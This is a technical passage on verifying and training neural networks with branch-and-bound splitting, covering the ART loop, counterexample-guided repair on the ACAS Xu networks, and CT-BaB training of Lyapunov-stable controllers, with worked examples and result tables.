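In BaBSB, Bunel and colleagues also try every dimension, but they use a fast estimate of the bound on each half and judge a split by its worse half. This can lead to a different choice. If one split leaves losses of 0 and 10 and another leaves 6 and 6, CT-BaB chooses the first, which has the lower total and finishes one half, while BaBSB chooses the second because its worse half is better. Both methods must bound 2d candidate halves for a box with d inputs, so the computation needed to choose a split grows with the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues found the extra computation modest for systems with two to eight inputs, because most boxes soon need no further splits and a graphics processor handles the others in parallel.

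Some inputs need no splitting. In the radar network, y₂ − y₁ falls as θ rises, whatever the value of v, so the worst case has θ at its lower limit. ReluVal looks for such monotone inputs and evaluates only the two ends of their range. With θ fixed at 0.5, the interval gap on the original box drops from 5.5 to 5, and only v is left to split. But the program must prove that the direction holds throughout the box, and a weight update during training can reverse it.

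### When a split fails to improve a bound

If one box lies inside another, the output interval of the smaller box lies inside that of the larger, a property Wang and colleagues call inclusion isotonicity. Shrinking a box therefore never makes the interval bounds worse, but the improvement can be tiny. Halving the radar box in θ alone reduces the gap from 5.5 to 5.25, while halving it in v alone reduces the gap to 3, and halving the range of an input that the network does not use does not reduce it at all.

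Splitting can even make linear bounds looser. CROWN chooses the slope of the lower line by area, and a split can change that choice. In the original radar network with v from 0 to 2 and θ from 0.5 to 2.5, the second ReLU has l = −2.5 and u = 1.5, so the rule picks slope 0, and the lower bound on y₂ − y₁ is −1.625, which is exact. Splitting the range of θ in half gives a box with θ from 0.5 to 1.5, where l = −1.5 and u = 1.5. The rule now picks slope 1, and the lower bound falls to −3.375, although the real minimum there is −1.125. The program can avoid this by keeping the old bound, which still holds on every part of the old box, or by optimising the slope for each box.

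### Splitting on ReLUs and merging neurons

Many verifiers split on the sign of z, the input to an unstable ReLU, instead of on a network input. One subproblem covers z ≤ 0 and the other z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is stable in both. The radar network's only unstable ReLU has z = v − θ, so a single split on z makes the network linear on each side of the line v = θ. Input splitting cannot do this with finitely many boxes, because some boxes always cross this line.

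The bounding method has to use the new constraint, though. For the side v ≥ θ, the network gives y₂ − y₁ = 1.5v − 2.25θ. The minimum over the whole box is −5.625, at v = 0 and θ = 2.5, which is no better than before the split. But that point has v < θ, so it isn't on this side. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes how β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, handles this. It subtracts β · (v − θ) from the expression for some β ≥ 0. The subtracted amount is never negative on this side, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1.5, only −0.75θ remains, and its minimum is −1.875, which is the true minimum on this side. The side v ≤ θ gives the same value with β = 0.5.

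Whether it is better to split the input region or to split on ReLUs depends mostly on the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting highly effective on small networks with few inputs. Smaller input ranges tighten the bounds in every layer, while a ReLU split may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it. Halving a box also never creates an empty subproblem. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, ReluVal splits the input and was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, which splits on ReLUs. The two also compute bounds differently, so the kind of split may not explain the whole speedup.

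Halving one pixel's range achieves little for images, which have thousands of inputs. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) therefore split only on ReLUs, which they describe as far more efficient for such inputs. They note that each ReLU split helps less when many ReLUs are unstable, so they tighten the bound with constraints that link several neurons. The search then needs fewer splits.

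Boxes have an advantage in training because each one contains the same inputs however the weights change. When the weights of the second radar unit change, the line v = θ moves, and "z ≥ 0" describes a different set of inputs than it did one step earlier. The two cases still cover every input, but the program's earlier results for either case may no longer apply. Shi and colleagues split only inputs, and they suggest splitting on internal activations during training as a possible way to handle systems with more inputs.

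When a controller acts on a machine repeatedly, Akinwande and colleagues' verifier can split the range of the machine's state at an intermediate time step as well as at the start. On two test systems, splitting at an intermediate step gave a final set of reachable states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than input splitting alone, but took 15 to 25% longer. Both methods used 96 pieces.

Merging neurons is instead meant to reduce the work of a slow but exact verifier. Elboher and colleagues merge two neurons of the same layer only if both push the final output in the same direction and their outgoing weights have the same sign. When a rise in either neuron raises the output and the outgoing weights are positive, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights from each source, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the originals. For example, incoming weights (1, −2) and (4,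 −1) become (4, −1). If the sources are ReLUs, their values are never negative, so the merged neuron's value is at least as large as either original's.

Undoing merges can recover only the precision lost by merging, whereas smaller boxes improve the bounds on the original network. Merging also reduced network size only modestly on ACAS Xu. Elboher and colleagues first copy neurons to sort them by their effect, which can make the network up to four times larger. When their better variant finished, the final network had 268.8 nodes on average, compared with 310 in the original. Merging makes sense when the verifier's running time rises steeply with network size. Certified training benefits less from merging because it uses fast bounds and changes the weights at every step.

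### Real violations and loose bounds

Wang and colleagues prove that repeatedly halving the input region brings the interval bound as close as desired to the network's real output range in finitely many steps. Enough splitting will therefore prove the radar property whenever the network satisfies it with a positive margin. If the margin is exactly zero, the bound may keep approaching the limit without ever reaching it.

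If the network violates the property, no amount of splitting can bring the loss to zero without a change to the weights. Suppose the output at some input x lies at distance d > 0 from the permitted outputs. Every partition has a box containing x, and the output bound on that box contains f(x), so the box's violation loss is at least d. For the original radar network, take x to be the corner v = 5, θ = 0.5, where d = 6.375/√2 ≈ 4.51. Even with a million boxes, the loss would be at least 4.51 on the box containing that corner, and positive on every box that includes any of the 55% of the region where the network is wrong.

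A positive loss alone does not show which case applies. The undivided radar box contains a real violation, with a value of 6.375, although Lin and colleagues argue that the loss there must be spurious. They reason that a real output with y₂ − y₁ = 11.875 would have to appear in one of the four pieces, and none of them allows more than 9.125. This is correct, but it shows only that 11.875 was too high.

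To confirm a violation, the program has to find an input and run the network on it. Separate intervals don't identify such an input, since the value 11.875 requires v to be 0 and 5 at once. A linear bound does, because it takes its worst value at a particular corner of the box, and Ferrari and colleagues run the network on that corner. In the radar example the corner is v = 5, θ = 0.5, where the network's output equals the bound's worst value, so one evaluation is enough to determine whether the property is violated.

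In larger networks, the corner may satisfy the property. Verifiers then search for a violation with an attack, which starts from points in the box and moves them in the direction that makes the output worse. Li and colleagues run this attack before splitting and again on the smaller boxes, where counterexamples may be easier to find. The true worst case lies between the worst output found and the bound. If the attack finds no violation but the bound still allows one, the box remains undecided.

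Classical CEGAR checks every counterexample against the original system. Suppose the merged network of Elboher and colleagues outputs 5 where the limit is 4, but the original network outputs 3 for the same input. The counterexample is then spurious, and they use it to decide which neuron to separate, looking for the place where merging distorted the values most. The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because finitely many separations restore the original network.

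Lin and colleagues don't check whether a violation is real and choose which boxes to split by the size of the loss alone. This would be wasteful for a fixed network, since splitting around a real violation can never prove the property. In training, however, the weights can still change to remove the violation, and the smaller boxes give tighter bounds in later steps. The program may still split a box when only the weights need to change, or adjust the weights when the only problem is a loose bound.

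CT-BaB, by Shi and colleagues, adds a partial check. It runs an attack on each box and adds the violation at the point found to the loss, scaled by a small coefficient. The gradient of this term comes from the network itself, not from a bound. In the radar example at v = 5, θ = 0.5, it would correctly push the weight w from the previous section upward, whereas separate intervals would push it downward. But CT-BaB does not use the attack to decide which boxes to split, so it splits every box it cannot verify, including those where the attack has just found a real violation.

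## The ART algorithm: training and splitting in one loop

ART, the training program of Lin and colleagues, alternates between changing the weights and splitting boxes until it can prove the property. It starts from a network, a set of labelled training examples and one or more properties. Each property applies to its own input region, which often starts as a single box, and the program keeps the boxes for all properties in one pool.

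### One round of the loop

Every round has four steps:

1. Compute the violation loss on every box and add up the results. Also compute the accuracy loss, which measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the labels.
2. If the total violation loss is zero and the accuracy loss is within a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
3. Otherwise, add the two losses together and change all the weights by one gradient step on the sum.
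4. Take the k boxes with the largest violation loss, cut each in half along the input with the highest score (gradient times width), and put the halves back in the pool.

The program runs the test before the weight update, so it returns the same weights it checked. If it updated the weights between the test and the return, the proof would not apply to the returned network.

One round on the original radar network can be worked out by hand, using separate intervals, k = 1, no training examples, and the learning rate of 0.01 that Lin and colleagues chose for this network. On the undivided box, the upper bound on y₂ − y₁ is 11.875. A plain gradient step on all eight weights lowers it to about 10.6. The real maximum also falls, from 6.375 to about 5.2. The weight w from the earlier example moves in the wrong direction, but the changes to the other weights outweigh this. Cutting the box at v =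 2.5 then gives two boxes with upper bounds of about 5.0 and 8.1. In the run that Lin and colleagues report, the loss reached zero after 11 rounds, by which point the program had divided the region into 76 boxes.

The split also changes the balance between the two losses. It raises the total violation loss from 10.6/√2 ≈ 7.5 to (5.0 + 8.1)/√2 ≈ 9.2, even though each half has a smaller loss than the whole. Because the total adds up the losses of all boxes, more boxes usually mean more weight on the property and less on the training examples. Lin and colleagues point out that each box's loss can have its own positive weight without affecting the proof, so a program could correct for this, for instance by weighting each box by its share of the region.

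### What Lin and colleagues prove

The case for the loop rests on six premises:

1. On every box, the bound contains all outputs that the network can produce.
2. If a box has zero violation loss, the property holds there.
3. The boxes cover the whole region after any number of rounds.
4. On smaller boxes, the gradient describes the real network better. This is usually true, though not for every single split.
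5. By following these gradients, training reaches weights with zero violation loss. The support for this is experimental.
6. The network stays accurate in the process. The support for this is experimental too.

Lin and colleagues prove the facts about the bound, zero loss and coverage, which are all that soundness requires. If the loop stops because its own test passes, the network satisfies every property, apart from possible rounding errors. They do not prove that the loop will stop, which depends on the optimisation.

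The published algorithm can run forever. There may be no network of the given size that meets both the property and the accuracy limit. The gradient steps may settle in a local minimum, where every small change increases the joint loss even though the violation loss is still positive. Or the weights may keep moving back and forth as reducing one loss increases the other. If the loop has not finished after 100 epochs (rounds of the loop), the implementation stops and leaves a network without a complete proof.

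*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) objects to training methods like ART mainly because they give no guarantee if training does not converge. Later methods with the same structure have the same weakness. For example, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes a method that refines a partition during training and yields a certificate when the loss reaches zero, but acknowledges that this may never happen.

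However, the final network may satisfy the property even if the run doesn't finish. If it does so with a positive margin, an engineer can freeze the weights and let a verifier continue splitting. Enough splits will then complete the proof, by the theorem of Wang and colleagues.

### Boxes that fail again after an update

A proof on a box applies to one set of weights, and the next gradient step changes them. For the repaired radar network, with 7 added to y₁, separate intervals give an upper bound of −0.125 on y₂ − y₁ on the piece with v from 2.5 to 5 and θ from 1.5 to 2.5, which proves the property there. The training examples might also include many objects that are moving away from the car and that the network should ignore. These lie outside the property's region, but lowering the score for reporting reduces the accuracy loss on them, so a gradient step might reduce the added constant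 from 7 to 6.8. The upper bound would then rise to 0.075, which no longer proves the property. The property would still hold, since the real maximum on this piece would be 4.125 − 6.8 = −2.675.

The joint loss does not keep a proved box proved. The box's violation loss is zero whether its bound is −0.125 or −10, so the gradient of that loss is also zero, and the box does not affect the weights until it fails.

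Lowering the bound on an unproved box can raise the bound on a proved one, because all boxes share the same weights. On the neighbouring piece, with v from 2.5 to 5 and θ from 0.5 to 1.5, the upper bound is 2.125, and one way to lower it is to reduce the weight of θ in the first hidden unit. The same change raises the bound on the proved piece by an equal amount. In a full gradient step on this small network, changes to other weights would outweigh this effect, but a network with thousands of weights and boxes has many more places where such conflicts can occur. In *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) likewise warn that retraining in general can introduce new errors because it changes all the weights without distinction.

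Like CT-BaB, ART keeps every box in the pool, so a box that fails again contributes to the next gradient and the program can split it further. Splits are permanent, so later rounds still benefit from the smaller boxes, but the program also keeps computing bounds for small boxes where one large box might now be enough. A weight update can undo a box's proof. This can delay the result but cannot make it unsound, because the final test checks all boxes with the same weights. A run may even reach a provably safe network whose accuracy is too low, then lose the proof while the accuracy improves.

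### Results on ACAS Xu

Lin and colleagues tested ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, of which earlier work had classed 36 as unsafe and 9 as safe. Because the original training data are not public, they drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points evenly from the input range and labelled each with the original network's advisory. Accuracy therefore means agreement with the original network, which scores 100% by definition.

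The program used DeepPoly bounds, a standard classification loss for accuracy, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most 100 epochs. Before the first weight update, it split the property regions into up to 5,000 boxes. After that it split up to k = 200 boxes per epoch, so the pool could grow to about 25,000. For comparison, Lin and colleagues also trained without any splitting, as DiffAI does:

| | With splitting | Without splitting |
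|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe networks: share proved safe after training | 100% | 94.44% (34 of 36) |
| Mean accuracy | 96.10% | 94.45% |
| Lowest accuracy | 90.38% | 87.88% |
| 9 safe networks: share proved safe after training | 100% | 88.89% (8 of 9) |
| Mean accuracy | 96.25% | 94.29% |
| Average training time per network | 69.39 s | 57.85 s |

Training on undivided regions succeeded for 42 of the 45 networks, so only three needed splitting to succeed. Splitting also raised the mean accuracy by almost two percentage points and took about 12 seconds longer.

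The comparison does not show how much of this gain comes from splitting during training. The runs with splitting start from a partition of up to 5,000 boxes and split further in each epoch, while the other runs do neither. A third set of runs, with the initial boxes but no later splits, would separate the two effects. Without it, the experiment supports the claim that splitting helps, but not the claim that refinement and weight updates help each other.

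The loss of accuracy is harder to justify. A mean accuracy of 96.10% means that the trained network gives a different advisory from the original at about one test point in 26. Most of these points lie far from the regions that the properties describe. The region for Property 2, which most of the unsafe networks violate, covers about one five-thousandth of the input range, so a test set of 5,000 points contains about one point from that region. Property 2 also requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score, which a network can satisfy without changing its best-scored advisory anywhere.

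Leino and colleagues show that the properties can be enforced without losing accuracy on these test points. They leave the network unchanged and append a layer that checks each input while the system is running. If the input lies in a property's region and the scores break the property, the layer reorders the scores, keeping the best advisory first whenever the property allows it. With this layer, all 36 unsafe networks satisfied the properties and kept 100% accuracy on the test sets of Lin and colleagues. The layer added 0.26 milliseconds of computation per use. The method covers nine of the ten properties, because property 1 limits the value of a score, not the order of the scores. The guarantee holds only while the layer stays in place. In their comparison, Leino and colleagues list a mean accuracy of 94.4% for ART on the unsafe networks, but Lin and colleagues report that figure only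 for training without splitting.

### Results on collision detection

In the second experiment, a network with six inputs predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The dataset comes with 500 properties, each of which defines a safety margin around a particular data point, so they are not global. The experiment tests whether ART can satisfy many small requirements at once.

| | Properties proved | Accuracy | Time |
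|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 328 of 500 | 99.87% | |
| ART without splitting | 420 of 500 | 86.3% | 419 s |
| ART with splitting | 481 of 500 | 96.83% | 583 s |

Lin and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 50, 128 and 50 units, which is a different architecture from the original network's. The improvement over 328 therefore reflects both the training method and the architecture. The two ART runs share an architecture, and between them splitting raised the number of properties by 61 and accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Splitting had a much smaller effect on ACAS Xu.

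The loop also did not stop by itself in this case. After 100 epochs it had settled in a local minimum with a positive violation loss. The other 19 properties remained unproved, though the network may satisfy some of them. The correction layer of Leino and colleagues enforced all 500 properties, and accuracy was 99.9%.

### A comparison with exact output sets

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compares its own repair method with ART, run with its default settings. The method computes the exact set of outputs for an input region instead of a bound. It finds the pieces of the region on which the network is linear, keeps the parts whose outputs break the property, and calculates the corners of each unsafe output set. The loss is the sum of the distances from these corners to the nearest permitted outputs. Only real violations therefore contribute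 to the loss and its gradient. One version trains on this loss alone and needs no training data. The other adds a loss on training examples to keep the network close to the original.

The test covered 35 unsafe networks, one fewer than Lin and colleagues counted, a difference that Yang and colleagues attribute to rounding.

| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
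| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Exact sets, no training data | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Exact sets, with training data | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

These results confirm the success rates that Lin and colleagues reported, and the accuracy is almost exactly the same as theirs. They also show that a network can be repaired with far fewer changed advisories than ART produces. ART with splitting changed the advisory at 3.77% of the test points on average, while the exact method without training data changed it at 0.26%.

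Yang and colleagues tracked accuracy during training and found that under ART it fell steeply in the first rounds, in some cases to below 20%, and then recovered. They suspect that ART first changes the weights a lot to make the network safe and only then regains accuracy from the training examples. A plain sum of losses over thousands of boxes would have this effect, because the loss for the property would dominate the first updates.

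Yang and colleagues also examined in detail one network that violated property 2 but already satisfied properties 3 and 4. The exact method removed the violation and left the output sets for properties 3 and 4 almost unchanged, whereas ART changed them substantially. They considered this repair needless and attributed it to ART's loose bounds. A loose bound can leave a positive loss on a property that already holds, as with the repaired radar network.

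The evidence that loose bounds cause the accuracy loss is good but not conclusive, because the two methods also differ in other ways. ART's loss on each box depends on a single worst point, while the exact method uses all corners of the unsafe sets. Yang and colleagues also chose the best of six settings for each network in the version with training data, but the version without training data reached 99.74% with only one setting. ART's results also support the explanation, since splitting tightens the bounds and raised the mean accuracy in both groups' tests.

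Exact sets take a long time to compute on large regions. Researchers number the ACAS Xu networks from N1,1 to N5,9, by previous advisory and by time until the loss of vertical separation. Properties 7 and 8, which apply to N1,9 and N2,9 respectively, both have large input regions. On these two networks, ART with splitting took 85 and 90 seconds, while the exact method took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds (about two hours and one hour). On the other 33 networks, the exact method was faster on average (65.5 seconds against 89.2), but its times ranged from 7 to 230 seconds, while ART's hardly varied. ART's running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, which the settings limit, whereas the exact method's depends on the number of linear pieces in the region, which nobody can limit in advance.

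### Retraining on counterexamples

Lin and colleagues argue that training on counterexamples is a poor substitute for training on boxes. As evidence, they cite their failed attempt to retrain eight ACAS Xu networks, which they stopped after 20 epochs because they saw no further improvement.

Later work had much more success with the same basic idea. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) searches for the inputs that break a property most severely and adds a penalty for each one to the training loss. If the retrained network still fails on a counterexample, the program doubles that counterexample's penalty and trains again. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier checks the whole region, and any violation it finds restarts the process. The verifier provides the proof, so the training loss only has to lead to a network that passes. SpecRepair succeeded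 on 28 of 36 instances, with a median accuracy of 99.5%. Six others reached the three-hour time limit, and two ended without a verdict.

These instances differ from the 36 unsafe networks of Lin and colleagues. *SpecRepair* pairs property 2 with 33 networks, property 7 with N1,9, property 8 with N2,9, and a combination of five properties with N2,9. That makes 36 instances on 34 networks, although one table caption gives the total as 35. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020), which introduced a rival tool called nRepair, has a different set of 36 tasks, with 34 networks that violate property 2, one that violates property 7 and one that violates property 8. These tasks involve only 35 networks because N2,9 violates both property 2 and property 8.

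All 28 of SpecRepair's successes were on property 2. It failed on property 7, property 8 and the combination. nRepair solved 29 of the same instances, also all for property 2, but its median accuracy was only 87.6%.

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) improved how SpecRepair interacts with the verifier and repaired property 2 on all 34 networks that violate it, using a verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds. The median accuracy was again about 99.5%, this time over a grid of more than 24 million inputs from which they had removed the counterexamples. With a verifier that always searches for the worst counterexample, most repairs needed fewer rounds of retraining, but each search took longer, and only 28 of the 34 repairs finished within three hours.

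A high median can hide a bad repair. In *SpecRepair*, the repaired version of N2,7 satisfied property 2 but agreed with the original network on only 14.5% of the test points. Boetius and colleagues got the same 14.5% for this network when a fast search supplied the counterexamples, and 99.5% when the verifier supplied them. Both repaired networks pass verification because property 2 doesn't require the right advisory.

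So Lin and colleagues were too pessimistic about property 2. Several differences could explain their result. Their eight networks covered all ten properties, including N1,9 and N2,9, and each network had to satisfy all of its properties together, whereas the later successes concern one property at a time. SpecRepair also raises its penalties until each counterexample disappears, and it can run for hours. On the large regions of properties 7 and 8, the evidence still favours ART, which repaired both networks in about a minute and a half each, while SpecRepair and nRepair repaired neither. On property 2, retraining on counterexamples preserves the original behaviour better, with about 99.5% agreement against about 96% for ART, though the groups used different test points. It also took longer, with a median of 573 seconds for SpecRepair, though on different hardware.

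Neither approach is guaranteed to finish. Boetius and colleagues prove that repair with worst-case counterexamples always ends for linear models and single ReLU units. For these, a worst input always lies at one of the box's finitely many corners, so the search eventually returns a corner that training has already dealt with. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the box and can move whenever the weights change. It is not known whether this kind of repair always ends for networks with bounded input regions, which include ACAS Xu.

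If the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples, even a simple repair can go on forever. Suppose the model is θ − x with a single weight θ, the property requires θ − x ≥ 0 for all x in [0, 1], and training sets θ to the smallest value that removes the counterexamples found so far. The smallest θ that satisfies the property is 1. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, with the Nth counterexample at 1/2 − 1/(N + 2), then θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. A search for the worst counterexample would return x = 1 and finish the repair in one step. Boetius and colleagues saw no such endless sequence in their experiments, where failed repairs ran out of time or could not remove a counterexample.

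Methods that don't prove the final network correct can be faster still. Liang and colleagues give each violating input a new label based on the outputs of nearby correct inputs, then retrain on the relabeled inputs. Their program repaired N1,9 in 175 seconds and N2,9 in 87 seconds, and every test sample was correct afterwards. But the guarantee is statistical and concerns only the share of sampled inputs that behave correctly.

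Another advantage of training on bounds rather than counterexamples is that it tightens the bounds, which helps when a verifier has to check the result. For a quadrotor controller, Li and colleagues report that certified training can produce a model that is five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

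## Training stable controllers with branch-and-bound

ART starts from labelled examples of the behaviour the engineer wants and adds the property as an extra requirement. Engineers designing a drone controller usually have no such examples. They have equations for how the drone moves and a state they want to keep it in, such as hovering on the spot. The property is that the drone returns to this state, and training has to find a controller that makes it do so. Like ART, CT-BaB uses output bounds, a partition and gradient steps, but it relies on a separate verifier to finish the proof.

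### Controllers and Lyapunov functions

The state x of a machine is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment. A quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane has six: horizontal position, height, tilt, and the speeds at which these three change. At every time step the controller, a neural network u, reads the state and sets the thrust. The equations of motion f then give the next state:

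x_next = f(x, u(x)).

The target x\* is an equilibrium, which means that a machine in state x\* stays there.

The ACAS Xu properties concern a single output of the network, whereas stability concerns an unlimited number of time steps. One way to handle many steps is to bound the state after each of them in turn, as the verifier of Akinwande and colleagues does over a fixed horizon. Lyapunov's method, which dates from 1892, needs only one step. It uses a function V that resembles energy: zero at x\* and positive everywhere else. Suppose that every step lowers V by at least a fixed fraction κ:

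V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x).

After t steps, V is then at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so V tends to zero and the state tends to x\*. This inequality is the decrease condition.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. (This is not the Yang group that computes exact output sets.) A point in the plane moves by x_next = x + 0.1u, and the controller is u = −x, so each step multiplies x by 0.9. If V is the squared distance from the origin, each step multiplies V by 0.81, which meets the decrease condition for κ = 0.1.

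Few real controllers can recover from every state, because motors have limited power. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine does reach x\*. Its exact shape is hard to find, so the programs look for a part of it that they can prove. They choose a box B of states around x\* and a threshold ρ, and define

S = all states x in B with V(x) < ρ.

The decrease condition on S is not quite enough, because a step could carry the machine out of B, where nothing is proved. So S needs a second condition, that x_next is in B. With both conditions and κ above zero, the proof is short:

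1. Take any x in S. By the decrease condition, V(x_next) ≤ V(x) < ρ.
2. By the second condition x_next is in B, so x_next is in S.
3. The same argument applies to x_next and to every later state. The machine never leaves S, and V shrinks to zero.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in B and then took the largest set of the form V < c that fits inside B. In the example, where B is the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, they could prove stability only within the disc of radius 1, which has an area of about 3.14. The definition of Yang and colleagues gives the whole square, with an area of 4. The change was essential for the quadrotor, because when Yang and colleagues required V to decrease everywhere in B, attacks found violations throughout training and the controllers were impossible to verify.

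### The condition as one function

The property now reads: for every x in B, if V(x) < ρ, then V decreases and the next state is in B. An "if … then" is the same as an "or", so each state must either lie outside S or meet both conditions. Shi and colleagues write this as a single function that must never be positive:

g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), relu(V(x_next) − (1 − κ)·V(x)) + overshoot(x_next) },

where the overshoot adds up how far x_next lies beyond the limits of B in each dimension. The minimum expresses the "or", as in the distance rules for ART. The sum expresses the "and", because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero.

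To see g at work, take the moving point with ρ = 1.5 and compare the good controller u = −x with a bad one, u = x, which pushes the point outwards by 10% per step:

| State | V | g for u = −x | g for u = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0775 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the second row, the bad controller raises V to 1.21, though the condition allows at most 0.9, and moves the point 0.1 outside the box. The total violation is (1.21 − 0.9) + 0.1 = 0.41. The third state lies outside S, so g is negative for both controllers, even though the bad one drives the point away.

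The function g is composed of the controller, the Lyapunov function and the equations of motion, and linear bounds can be computed for the whole composition. The formula for V guarantees that V is zero at x\* and positive elsewhere, so this condition needs no proof. For the quadrotor, V is a quadratic function whose trainable coefficients can never make it negative. For simpler machines, V is the absolute value of a small network's output, shifted to be zero at x\*, plus a term that grows with the distance from x\*.

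### Training with CT-BaB

CT-BaB first cuts B into a uniform grid. It divides the range of each state variable into equal segments no longer than a common limit, which it chooses so that the number of boxes is close to the batch size (30,000 in the first version of the paper). For each box, linear bounds give an upper limit ḡ on g, and an attack searches the box for a state a where g is as large as possible. The loss is

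average over all boxes of [ relu(ḡ + ε) + λ · relu(g(a) + ε) ] + region term,

where ε = 0.01 asks for a small margin and λ = 0.0001 sets the weight of the attack.

The attack term is meant to remove most real violations early, so that the bounds can then be used mainly to make the property provable. The attack is also useful for boxes that remain unproved at the end, because a stronger verifier has a good chance of proving those in which the attack finds no violation. However, g(a) cannot exceed ḡ, so with this λ the attack contributes at most a ten-thousandth as much to the loss as the bound does.

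ART adds up the losses of its boxes, while CT-BaB averages them, which keeps the loss on the same scale however many boxes there are. The average can still rise after a split because every box has equal weight, regardless of its volume. A small part of B that the program has cut into thousands of boxes therefore has more weight than a large part that it proved as a single box, so training concentrates where the proof is hardest.

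After each epoch, the program halves every box with ḡ > 0 along the dimension where the split lowers the loss most. Most cuts are made where at least one state variable is near its target value. V is small there, so the decrease the program has to prove is also small, and it is zero at the equilibrium.

Without the region term, training could satisfy g ≤ 0 trivially by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere. S would then shrink to a tiny patch around x\*, and nearly every state in B would be exempt from the decrease condition. To prevent this, CT-BaB draws random states from B at each step and counts how many lie in S. If the share is below a target, it adds a penalty that pushes V down at the sampled states outside S. Shi and colleagues set the target for each machine as high as they could without training breaking down, which was 10% for the quadrotor and between 50% and 90% for machines with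 two state variables.

V is a trainable function, so training could make it small outside the box B. A step out of B would then look like progress towards the target. To prevent this, CT-BaB treats V as at least ρ + ε for any next state outside B.

The loss has no term for accuracy. The property conflicts with the region term instead, so making the property provable shrinks the region of attraction, whereas in ART it reduces the network's accuracy.

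### How the verifier finishes the proof

Unlike ART, CT-BaB does not have to prove the property on every box during training. In the first version of the paper, about 12% of the quadrotor's boxes were still unproved when training ended. The verifier α,β-CROWN then keeps splitting, with the weights fixed, until it has proved the property on all of B.

The verifier starts from the partition that CT-BaB saved at the end of training instead of the undivided box B. This is sound because the saved boxes cover B. On the hardest machine that Shi and colleagues tested, verification took 0.8 hours with the saved partition and more than 12 hours without it. Splitting during training therefore does part of the verifier's search in advance, in addition to improving the gradients.

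A coding error can leave part of B unverified. In 2023, Wu and others published a verified controller for a planar aircraft with six state variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. They meant to exclude only a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, where every variable has an absolute value below 0.1. Yang and colleagues found that the code instead excluded every state in which any variable was that small, so the proof covered only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the box. CT-BaB's partitions suggest that the excluded states were also harder to verify, since most of its cuts fall where some variable is near zero. After Wu and others corrected the code, training for this aircraft no longer succeeded.

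### Comparison with counterexample-guided training

Yang and colleagues train on individual states instead of boxes. Their program uses attacks to find states in B that violate the property, adds them to a growing training set, and adjusts the controller and V on this set. Earlier programs of this type called a slow exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Attacks need much less computation and work well enough that the verifier has to run only after training. To enlarge the region, the program picks a set of states that should be inside S and penalises those with V above ρ. It picks them using a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller for a linear approximation of the machine. The program also penalises large weights, which makes the network easier to verify.

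The test systems are a pendulum that the controller has to swing upright, a vehicle that follows a path, and the quadrotor. Some tests use output feedback, where the controller receives only sensor readings, not the true state. In these tests, the quadrotor's lidar sensor measures distances along six rays, and a second network, the observer, estimates the state from them. The box has to cover every combination of state and estimation error, so it has eight dimensions for a quadrotor flying at constant height.

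The times in the table are for verification only. The pendulum and path-tracking results come from the first version of the paper by Shi and colleagues, and the quadrotor results come from the revised version.

| Machine | Dimensions | Counterexample-guided | CT-BaB | Proved region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, high torque limit | 2 | 33 s | 32 s | 2.1 times larger |
| Pendulum, low torque limit | 2 | 25 s | 26 s | 1.5 times larger |
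| Path tracking, high torque limit | 2 | 39 s | 31 s | 1.2 times larger |
| Path tracking, low torque limit | 2 | 34 s | 27 s | 1.1 times larger |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 times larger |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times larger |

On the two-dimensional systems, much of the time goes into starting the verifier, so there is little time to save. The quadrotor results are much more impressive because verification is faster even though the region is larger, which would normally make the proof harder.

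The factors of 16 and 164 are ratios of volume, which grows much faster than width in high dimensions. A region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide in each, and one with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide. As a share of the box B, the proved region grew from about 42% to 86% for the pendulum with the high torque limit, and from about 0.1% to 2% for the quadrotor with full knowledge of the state. The quadrotor may recover from many other states in the box, but the proof does not cover them.

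The decrease condition for the quadrotor is also weaker than the definition suggests. According to the first version of the paper, both groups set κ to 0.001 for the pendulum and the vehicle but to 0 for the quadrotor. With κ = 0, the inequality requires only that V never rises. This is enough to prove that the quadrotor stays in S forever, but not that it converges to the hovering state, which needs a strict decrease.

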